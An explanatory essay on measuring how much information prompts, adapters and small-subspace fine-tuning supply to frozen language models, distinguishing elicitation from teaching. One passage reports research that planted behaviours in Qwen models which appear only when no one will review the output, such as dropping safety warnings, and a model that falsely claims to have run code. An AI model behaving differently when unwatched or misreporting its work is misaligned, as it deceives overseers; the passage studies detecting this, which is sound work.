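# Measuring how much information an intervention supplies to a frozen language model

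## What it means to supply information to a frozen model

A frozen language model is a trained model whose original weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are kept unchanged. An intervention is something small added to the model to raise its score on a task, such as a prompt, a few training examples, or a small set of new weights in a separate file. Small interventions can raise scores a great deal. Researchers are now trying to measure how much information an intervention supplies, and they hope the amount will show whether an ability came from the intervention or was already in the model.

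A frozen model answers 30% of the questions on a test correctly, and after an evaluator makes a small addition, it answers 70% correctly. The model may have had a latent ability, meaning one that it has but does not show under ordinary prompting, and the addition brought it out. This is elicitation. Or the model may have lacked the ability and the addition supplied it, which is teaching. The evaluator cannot tell from the scores which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can give the same starting score, and that elicitation and teaching both raise it. The correct answer is known only for test models in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability.

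*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) tested three open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. After pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems right. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, and it includes the Python script but not the software libraries the script calls. Reading comprehension and multi-step arithmetic seem very unlikely to fit into 545 bytes, so most of what produced the 72.2% was presumably already in the model's 32 billion weights.

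The same problem arises in tests of dangerous skills. A developer may decide to publish a model's weights because the model scored badly on such a test. But if the ability is latent, anyone who downloads the weights can make the small addition needed to elicit it. According to Donoway and colleagues, people with limited resources may manage to elicit a latent ability, whereas the information barrier to teaching an absent one is higher and more predictable. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments in which a few bits in a single example sometimes unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

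Money is also a barrier, though sometimes a very low one. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and reported a gain of more than 20% in reasoning performance for about nine dollars of training and evaluation. But an intervention's size in bits is a different measure from its cost in dollars. A tiny intervention can be expensive to find, since the search may take a large dataset and many training runs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. That is arguably the right count for the risk from published weights, because one group can pay for the search and everybody else can copy the 545 bytes.

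### How information gets in

The simplest way to supply information to a frozen model is a prompt, which is text the model receives before the question and may include instructions or a few solved examples. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Someone can also supply training data for the recipient to train on, or do the training beforehand and supply the resulting weight update.

Sending the data and sending the update can give the recipient the same model, but the two differ greatly in size. The largest dataset in the experiments of Vergara-Browne and colleagues was about 3×10⁷ bits, while an update to all the weights of their smallest model would take 3×10⁹ bits, even at one bit per weight. The update would be a hundred times as long as the data, so much of its length could not be information from the data.

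Researchers often avoid updating every weight and train an adapter instead, a small set of new weights that they add to the frozen model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model does most of its computing by multiplying lists of numbers by large weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (a/r)BA

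Here r is the rank, B has r columns, A has r rows, and a is a fixed scale. Training changes only B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the frozen one. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that even a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters when applied to all the weight matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

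The information an adapter holds depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to reproduce example answers token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. SFT doesn't distinguish the parts of an example that matter for the task from those that don't, so it gives the writer's phrasing the same weight as the step that solves the problem.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example answers. The model generates several answers to each problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same problem. Because the model writes all the answers, only the verdicts come from outside. A right-or-wrong verdict on a thousand-token answer therefore supplies at most one bit of information,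 while an example answer of the same length may supply much more.

### Bits and code length

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers single out one of eight equally likely possibilities, and b of them single out one of 2ᵇ. There are only 2ᵇ different strings of b bits, so interventions of that length can turn a given frozen model into at most 2ᵇ different models. The intervention picks one of these, and everything else behind the resulting behaviour must come from the frozen weights or the software around them.

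If a model gives an outcome probability p, the code length of that outcome is −log₂ p, the number of bits it takes to send the outcome to somebody who has the same model. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their code lengths add. A token with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/4 takes 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, code length is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss that language models are trained to minimise.

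A sender can't transmit 0.015 of a bit on its own, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole message as one number. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first token, and keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token. The sender then divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and repeats this for the rest of the message. The final interval is as wide as the probability of the whole sequence. Writing a binary fraction inside it takes about −log₂ of that width in bits, with an overhead of a bit or two for the entire message. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the tokens.

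Code length captures differences that a test score misses. On a question with four options, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.24 and some wrong answer 0.28 gets the question wrong, and so does a model that gives the right answer 0.01. Both models get the same score, but the right answer's code length is 2.1 bits under the first and 6.6 bits under the second. For the same reason, a rise in score from 30% to 70% is not enough to calculate how many bits the intervention saved.

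A good predictor makes the code short, but the receiver has to get hold of the predictor first. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for both and prefers whatever makes the total smallest:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

Suppose the data are the right answers to 1,000 four-option questions. A plain list of them takes 2,000 bits. With a model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.9, they take about 152. If describing the model takes 500 bits, the total is 652 and the model is worth sending. If describing it takes 5,000 bits, the plain list is shorter, and the model may be little more than an indirect copy of the answers. Whether a model is worth sending also depends on the amount of data, since with 100,000 questions the same 5,000-bit model would reduce the total from 200,000 bits to about 20,200.

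For a frozen model, only the L(model) term of the sum changes. Sender and receiver both have the original weights, so L(model) is just the length of the intervention. This works well for a prompt, but a weight update written out in full can run to billions of bits, most of them overhead. Donoway and colleagues avoid this problem by having the sender transmit the training labels (the right answers) one after another while the receiver repeats the training. They build on this code to define excess description length, their proposed measure of what training has added.

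### Occupied, storable and task-relevant bits

When someone calls an intervention small, they may mean that its file is short, that it can hold little information, or that it carries little information about the task. These three quantities can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same adapter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained an adapter of 2.2 million parameters on three-digit addition. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the adapter occupies about 35 million bits, but it can store far less information than that. The researchers measured capacity by making adapters memorise sequences of random tokens. On a small test model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At the lower rate, the addition adapter could store about 4.4 million bits. Relative to control adapters trained on other sums, it stored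 only about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples when trained with SFT and about 57 when trained with GRPO, at about the same accuracy.

Tan and colleagues got the 193 bits by measuring how much better the adapter compressed its own training answers than comparable answers it had never seen. Anything it had learned about addition in general would help with both, so the figure excludes it. The evaluator in the puzzle wants to measure that excluded part, the task-relevant bits, which are the information in an intervention that improves predictions on new questions. An adapter that has only memorized random sequences has no task-relevant bits.

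They are also the hardest to measure. Thinking Machines mentions one classic estimate, which adds up the model's code lengths for all the training data during the first pass. This gives an upper bound on the information needed to memorise the dataset, but the company's researchers say it overstates what a model needs to do better on new data.

File size, by contrast, is easy to measure, but it gives only an upper limit on the information supplied. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by reinforcement learning on 13 parameters. These take up 26 bytes, so they supplied at most 208 bits. A large file can still supply little information. The rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters and occupies 48 million bits at 16 bits each, yet Thinking Machines put the information from a whole reinforcement-learning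 run, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each, at 320,000 bits. File size would overstate that supply by a factor of 150. But an intervention may supply a lot even if it is only an adapter. Tan and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from smaller models, that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 80 million bits, which is plenty of room for teaching.

Even with a firm ceiling on the information supplied, such as 208 bits (26 bytes), it is not obvious what the model already contained. One theory from Morris and colleagues is that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, in which case part of the improvement from the 26 bytes may have been recall.

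A small supply of information does not necessarily indicate a latent ability. If the right option on a test were always the longest one, a single sentence could convey that rule, and a model that had never come across it might go from 30% to nearly 100%. The sentence would be teaching the model something new, but it would take few bits because the rule is short. The supply should therefore be compared with the number of bits needed to reach the same score without the frozen model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make that comparison precise using task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

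A frozen model scores s₀ on a task under ordinary prompting and s₁ with an intervention that supplies at most b bits about the task. The evaluator wants to know which values of s₀, s₁ and b imply that the model already had the ability to score s₁. If b is too large to support that conclusion, the evaluator also wants to know whether this means the intervention taught the model that ability.

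## Fine-tuning inside small subspaces

The oldest way to measure a small intervention is to count its trainable parameters. A network with D weights can be treated as a point in a D-dimensional space, and training moves that point. If the point can move in only d directions, then d parameters describe the whole change. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how small d can get before training fails, and called the smallest value that works the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

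Their first example is a toy problem. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions without violating any of them. The intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10, the number of conditions training has to satisfy.

For a real network nobody can calculate the set of solutions, so Li and colleagues found d by trial. They wrote the weights as

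θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero, and P is a D × d matrix of random numbers that the experimenter draws once and keeps fixed. Each column of P is a direction in weight space, and training changes only z, which sets how far the weights move along each direction. LoRA trains both of its thin matrices, so it also learns the directions. The experimenter repeats training with larger and larger d until the network scores well enough.

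The researchers first wanted a score indistinguishable from that of normal training, but the d this required varied widely. Matching a well-tuned network could take nearly all D directions, while in other cases the restriction itself slightly improved the score and the required d dropped sharply. After looking at plots of score against d, they settled on 90% of the normally trained network's score as a reasonable compromise. The d needed to reach this threshold is called d90.

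Random directions can lead to a solution because a random slice with enough dimensions is likely to meet the solution set. On a sheet of paper, for example, a random line almost always crosses a given line, because only parallel lines miss. In D dimensions, a random flat slice of d dimensions almost always meets a flat solution set of s dimensions, provided that d + s is at least D. The solution sets of real networks are not flat. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional slice meets the solution set with probability one. This gives D − s for a flat set, but in general the answer depends on the set's whole shape. A random line can miss even a large disc, and the paper proves that any solution set of limited extent has intrinsic dimension D, the highest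 possible.

In practice, it is enough for the slice to come close to the solution set with high probability. Araya and colleagues interpret the accuracy threshold as a thickening of the solution set. A thicker set is easier to hit, so lowering the threshold can only lower the intrinsic dimension. Their definition requires only that the slice contain a solution, whereas in an experiment the training also has to find it.

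### Networks that start from random weights

Li and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to small control problems, including balancing a pole (the inverted pendulum) and playing the video game Pong. The classifiers were trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Some of them used LeNet, an early convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring pixels.

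| Task | Network | Weights (D) | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, labels shuffled | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Inverted pendulum | fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Pong | convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

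Network size had little effect on d90. Across twenty fully connected networks for MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. The fit between network and task mattered more. Applying the same random reordering to the pixels of every image raised LeNet's d90 from 290 to 1,400, because LeNet relies on relationships between neighbouring pixels, which the reordering destroyed. The fully connected network's d90 stayed at 750, because that network doesn't depend on which pixels are adjacent.

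With shuffled labels there is no rule to learn, so the network can only memorise. In this case the researchers measured accuracy on the training images. The network needed 190,000 directions for 50,000 images, or 3.8 per label, so d90 does depend on how much a network has to learn.

All these networks started from random weights, so θ₀ did not already contain the abilities they gained. A random network cannot read digits, but training 750 numbers brought one to 90% of full performance. Training four numbers was enough to balance the pole. Training supplied these abilities, with help from the design of the network. A small d90 therefore doesn't show on its own that an ability was already present in θ₀.

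### Starting from a pre-trained model

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used the same equation but set θ₀ to the weights of a pre-trained model. They worked mainly with BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers fine-tuned to classify sentences. These models are tiny by present standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest, though later experiments build on them.

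The first obstacle was memory. For RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000, the matrix P alone would take up 1.42 terabytes. The researchers replaced it with the Fastfood transform, a chain of cheap operations whose combined effect resembles multiplication by a large random matrix:

M = HGΠHB

B first flips the signs of the numbers at random. Then H mixes them, Π shuffles them, G multiplies each by a random draw from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again. H is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1, so each of its outputs is a sum of all the inputs with various signs. A computer can do this mixing quickly without storing H, and can recreate B, Π and G from a random seed.

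They also tried a variant that takes account of the model's layers. In the plain version, one random projection covers all the weights alike. In the layer-scaled version, each layer i has a trained factor λᵢ that sets how strongly the projection acts on it:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

A model with m layers spends m of its d numbers on these factors and has d − m left for z.

Their two main tests were MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP, a similar test for pairs of questions. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs and QQP has about 363,000. For each model and dataset they ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates. With layer scaling, RoBERTa-Large had a d90 of 207 on MRPC and 774 on QQP, while the smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. The 207 numbers include everything trained, even the new output layer that turns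 the model into a classifier. Together with the random seed, they fit into less than a kilobyte.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the description length of the task for someone who already has the pre-trained model, which is the L(model) term in the MDL sum. If pre-training already supplies part of what a task requires, this term should shrink as pre-training goes on. To test this, they trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 updates and estimated d90 on six datasets after every 10,000. It fell steadily, although the model never trained on those datasets during pre-training. The cut-off for each checkpoint was 90% of its own fully fine-tuned score, and checkpoints with a lower d90 tended to score higher, so they were generally reaching a higher target with fewer trained parameters.

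This is better evidence than the 207 by itself, because only θ₀ changes while the architecture, the task and the training examples stay the same. Some early checkpoints have no d90, either because full fine-tuning could not beat always giving the most common answer or because training in the subspace was unstable. In the first case, training every parameter on the task's examples could not match what training a few hundred numbers achieved from a later checkpoint.

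Their comparison of model sizes is weaker. Across more than a dozen published models, the larger ones tended to have a lower d90 on MRPC. But these models also differed in their training data and methods, and the researchers say that an experiment that varied only size would have needed too much computing. Still, size made almost no difference on MNIST, where the networks started from random weights, so the advantage of the larger language models probably comes from what they learn in pre-training.

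### What the 90% threshold hides

The MRPC development set, on which researchers usually report scores, has 408 sentence pairs, and 279 of them are paraphrases. A program that always answers "paraphrase" therefore scores 68.38%. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports 84.46% for BERT-base after full fine-tuning, a gain of 16.1 points over that baseline. The cut-off, 90% of the fine-tuned score, is 76.01%, which is only 7.6 points above the baseline. A model can therefore reach the cut-off with 47% of the gain from full fine-tuning, or 32 more correct pairs than the baseline.

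If F is the score after full training and M the score for always guessing the majority class, the share of the gain that the cut-off requires is

(0.9F − M) / (F − M)

For RoBERTa-base, which Zhang and colleagues brought to 89.31%, the share is 57%. For a network that reaches 98% on ten equally common digits, it is 89%. The d90s of a digit classifier and a paraphrase classifier therefore correspond to different degrees of success and are not directly comparable. If the majority class made up 80% of a test and full training reached 88%, the cut-off would be 79.2%, and a model that always chose the majority class would pass it.

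In the same experiments, one model apparently learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base in a random subspace with 32 directions in each of its twelve layers. Its score on MRPC, averaged over five runs, was 68.38%, exactly the same as when they froze those layers altogether. Always giving the same answer also scores 68.38%, but this is 77% of the fully trained score, so plotting performance as a share of F makes the model look mostly trained.

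Also, d90 does not use s₀, the model's score before the intervention. BERT and RoBERTa get a new output layer with random weights for each task, so their initial answers are meaningless, and part of z must establish which output stands for "paraphrase". A current model that answers in words has a meaningful starting score, and a measure of elicitation should use it.

### The choice of directions

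To improve on random directions, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned all of a model's weights on a task, saving 32 checkpoints along the way (64 for the largest dataset). For each layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then reset the model to its pre-trained weights and trained it only along those directions. On MRPC, RoBERTa-base reached 87.21%, compared with 68.38% for the same number of random directions. Over eight language tasks, it averaged 84.40%, compared with 71.13% for random directions and 85.43% for full fine-tuning.

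The intervention supplied more than its 384 numbers, 32 for each layer. The directions came from a full fine-tuning run on the same task, so they already contained information from the task's training examples. The researchers also trained the output layer and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, without restricting them to the subspace. Those two layers have far more than 384 weights.

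In the extreme case, the only column of P is the difference between the weights of any fully fine-tuned model and its starting weights. Setting the single entry of z to 1 then reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. By this count every task has an intrinsic dimension of one, even memorising 50,000 random labels, because all the information has moved from z into P.

A count of trained numbers is therefore informative only if nobody looked at the task when choosing the directions, as with a random projection. Even if an experimenter tried 1,000 random seeds and kept the best, the choice would add only about ten bits. But the count also depends on the kind of random projection. On MRPC, layer scaling lowered the d90 of RoBERTa-Large from 322 to 207 and that of BERT-Large from 2,493 to 1,037, with the same models and examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimate crude and think the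 true value is probably much lower.

Directions from other tasks are a middle case. Zhang and colleagues built a shared subspace from their eight tasks and, for each task, removed the direction that came from that task. With the remaining seven directions, RoBERTa-base scored 80.44% on MRPC, just above its 90% cut-off of 80.38%. Aghajanyan and colleagues needed 896 random directions to reach the same cut-off with the same kind of model, although their count also covered the output layer. The seven directions contain nothing from MRPC's examples. Apparently the model's weights move in similar ways when it learns related tasks, which fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on something general in the model. Still, the directions came from the other tasks' training data, which the pre-trained model did not have.

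### Training a handful of individual weights

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) extended this work to newer models and used it to study latent abilities directly. They trained a few randomly chosen parameters, which is simpler than using a projection that spreads each number over all the weights. In the equation above, this corresponds to each column of P having a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

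They also changed the yardstick, from a share of the final score to the share of the gap that training closes between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one:

gap recovered = (s₁ − s₀) / (s_full − s₀)

Suppose a model scores 30% before training and 70% after full fine-tuning. At 50% it has recovered half the gap, and at 68% it has recovered 95%. The d90 cut-off would be 63%, which is 82.5% of the gap. A model that has learned nothing gets zero on this measure, whatever its starting score.

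Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered at most 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The researchers treat these counts as upper bounds on the number required, because fewer might be enough if they were chosen better. They report that the pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and that it also held when the models used more computing per answer.

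A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. The curve is useful for prediction, but it rises smoothly, so no point on it marks where elicitation might end and teaching begin. Any dividing line has to come from comparing curves, for instance from how far to the right the curve lies for an ability the model is known to lack. *Quantifying Elicitation* presents the relation between parameter count and access to existing abilities only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching. The later *Bits That Count* draws the distinction by the information learned, not by the number of weights trained.

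The result also depends on which model is frozen. When Morris and colleagues trained 100 parameters, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%, though part of that difference may have existed before training.

### From few directions to a latent ability

The argument that fine-tuning in a small subspace reveals a latent ability is much the same as the one for the 545-byte maths program: a few hundred numbers are too few to contain the ability, so it must already have been in the frozen weights.

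The MNIST classifier shows that 750 trained numbers can supply an ability the frozen weights lacked, if the ability is as simple as reading digits. Nobody would expect so few numbers to encode the English language, so in the case of MRPC, RoBERTa's knowledge of words and grammar almost certainly came from pre-training. Whether RoBERTa could already judge paraphrases is less clear. A fluent Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese from a short course because she already knows much of what she needs, but she could not speak Portuguese before the course. Similarly, a low d90 supports the claim that the frozen weights make a task learnable with few trained numbers. To conclude that the model already had the ability, one also needs to show that a similar model without the ability needs more trained numbers to learn the task by the same method.

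*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for behaviours rather than abilities. All the models were capable of the behaviours, and the researchers wanted to know which models had a hidden tendency towards one. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One version, for example, would then leave out warnings about obvious dangers. Each version had a control that behaved well in either case, and the researchers could not tell the two apart using ten kinds of prompting attack.

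The researchers then trained both members of each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a random 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than the control. The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. In an earlier search, researchers found prompts that trigger this but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought the false claims about code to 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

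These comparisons work only at intermediate parameter budgets. With too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the control caught up. On seven models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B, the separation was clearest at 10–20% of a rank-16 adapter, which is still millions of parameters, far more than the 10 to 100 in *Quantifying Elicitation*. The training may explain part of this difference. The learning rate on those seven models was 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the usual optimisers move a weight by about that much per step, so a weight can move only about 0.02 in 100 steps. Changing a handful of weights by so little may hardly affect the output. If so, failure at a small budget reflects the training more than the contents of the model.

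Needing many parameters also does not reliably show that the ability was absent. One of the five hidden behaviours was laziness, in which the model completes only some of the items on a list. At a budget of 5%, every model struggled to learn this, including the one that already had the tendency. Kane and colleagues suspect that the task format caused the difficulty. They have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and they did not test it against other methods in a realistic audit.

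Even with a good control, a random projection and a sensible threshold, d is only a count of coordinates. Each coordinate is a real number, which can in principle hold unlimited information. Li and colleagues note that they measure description length in degrees of freedom, not bits, and that the two are proportional if every coordinate has the same precision. At 32 bits each, RoBERTa-Large's 207 coordinates for MRPC occupy 6,624 bits. The roughly 3,700 training pairs have yes-or-no labels, which contain at most about 3,700 bits in total, so the coordinates nominally had room for every label in the training set. Only a measurement of how much information a trained coordinate can store would show whether they could have held the labels in practice.

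## Converting parameters into bits

In principle a single trained number can hold a whole dataset. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi showed that a formula with one parameter can fit any scatter plot. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, used a similar formula to draw animals, play a voice saying "Hello world" and produce small colour images:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is a position in the dataset (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of bits of precision for each value, and α is the only number that depends on the data.

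Suppose the data are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.3125. In binary, to four places, these are 0.1000, 0.1100 and 0.0101. Writing their digits one after another gives α = 0.100011000101, which is 0.548095703125 in decimal. The first four binary digits of α give the first value. Multiplying α by 16 moves the digits four places to the left, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.11000101, which starts with the second value. Repeating this step gives the third. The sine formula does the same thing with a smooth function.

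This model has only one parameter, α, however large the dataset is. Counting the digits of α is a more sensible way to measure the model's size. A thousand values at 8 bits each take 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits, and Boué needed special software to do arithmetic with numbers that long. The formula also learns nothing from the data, and it cannot predict how a time series continues because the digits of α run out after the last value.

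A parameter stored on a computer usually has 16 or 32 bits, which limits how much information it can hold. Training cannot use all of that capacity. RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers have 6,624 bits in total, at 32 bits each. To fill them with MRPC labels, training would have to find the exact setting of each bit that makes the network give the right answers, and gradient descent is nowhere near that precise.

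### Capacity on random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information training can store in a model. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Since the sequences contain no pattern, a model that has stored nothing about a sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model encodes a sequence in 500 bits, it has stored 204 bits about that sequence. They added up the stored bits over the whole training set, repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets until the total stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity.

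The models used the GPT-2 design, had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and trained from random weights for a million steps. Capacity grew in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so training used about a third of one bit of the 16 extra bits per parameter for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated around 2 bits per parameter by counting facts. All these figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss a better way of packing the data.

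At 4 bits each, RoBERTa's 207 numbers could hold 828 bits, less than a quarter of the bits in the training labels. Even 828 is probably an overestimate, because a random direction in weight space seems to store less than an ordinary weight. In the shuffled-label test of Li and colleagues, memorising 50,000 digit labels took 190,000 random directions. A label with ten possible values carries 3.3 bits, so the labels held about 166,000 bits, or less than 0.9 per direction. At that rate, the 207 numbers would hold about 180 bits. This conversion is rough because the networks differ, but the 207 numbers almost certainly could not store all the training labels.

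### Capacity of adapters

Tan and colleagues ran the same test on adapters, using the same 704-bit sequences. Measuring an adapter is more complicated because the model beneath it is already fitted to real language. Before the adapter is trained, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits to encode an average random sequence, compared with 704 for a plain list. The adapter has to eliminate this excess first, and the method counts no information for a sequence until its code length falls below 704 bits.

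This measurement can leave out a lot of stored information. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored about 1.2 million bits, 54% of the total in 3,200 sequences. With 6,400 sequences, the reading for the same kind of adapter was zero because training had not brought any sequence below 704 bits. The researchers therefore tried several dataset sizes and kept the highest reading.

Measured capacity also depends on training time. On a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, readings were 14–34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, when they were still rising slowly. By then full fine-tuning had reached 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. A rank-16 LoRA adapter reached 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. The rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as the rank-1 adapter but holds about 23 times as much information.

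### Matched parameter budgets

Researchers often compare two interventions with the same number of parameters so that neither has an advantage from size alone. This is a reasonable control for memory and file size, but it does much less to equalise information, as four of the interventions that Tan and colleagues tested on the small model show. Each total here is the number of trained parameters multiplied by the measured rate.

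| What is trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Prompt of 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

Each of these files occupies about 1.2 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, but the first holds 17 times as much information as the last.

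In a language model, attention gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter stores more because it changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

Part of the difference may be that attention adapters learn more slowly. The MLP adapter held 1.9 times as much per parameter as the attention adapter after 16,000 steps, but only 1.5 times as much after 256,000. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about 410,000 parameters each and much shorter training, the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, the attention adapter stored nothing. They accept that a different optimiser setting might narrow the gap,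 so their results measure an adapter's capacity under a particular training method.

The scale of the frozen model's output also affects capacity. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers put the same rank-16 adapter on the pre-trained small model and on a copy with random weights. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the first and 0.71 on the second. The difference came from the scale of the logits rather than from what the pre-trained model had learned. The random model's logits were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did, so even a perfectly memorised token still needed more than 5 of its 11 bits.

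They then added one more trained parameter, which multiplies all the logits. With this addition, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pre-trained model. The random model's adapter now stored 635,000 bits in total, up from about 140,000. The added parameter made this possible by allowing the other 197,000 parameters to have a full effect on the output, not by holding the extra bits itself.

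An adapter's capacity for arbitrary data therefore doesn't measure the quality of the frozen model, since an adapter can store as much on a model with no knowledge as on one trained on Wikipedia. The same adapter can also have very different capacities on two frozen models for reasons unrelated to any latent ability. The paired controls of Kane and colleagues avoid most of this problem because both models in a pair have the same architecture and origin and receive the same kind of update. A comparison of Qwen with Llama at 100 parameters lacks these controls.

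Training about 58,000 attention parameters for every 38,400 MLP parameters would equalise the adapters' capacity. The amount of information they hold after ordinary training would still depend on the data and on whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

### Trained prompts

The prompt in the table consists of trained vectors rather than text. In prompt tuning, the experimenter places these vectors in front of the question, where the vectors for ordinary tokens would go. The trained vectors can take values that don't correspond to any word.

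The figure of 0.19 bits per parameter comes from one run with 64 sequences and a tiny frozen model, so it is weak evidence that trained prompts are almost useless for storage. Tan and colleagues themselves mention a proof that a transformer of constant size can memorise a large dataset through a fairly short prompt, although gradient descent may not find such a prompt.

The results are very different for a larger frozen model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers trained input vectors until a frozen model could reproduce a given text from them. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, and the number of tokens grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Each vector has 2,048 entries, so the 16 vectors contain 32,768 trained numbers, slightly fewer than the prompt in the table.

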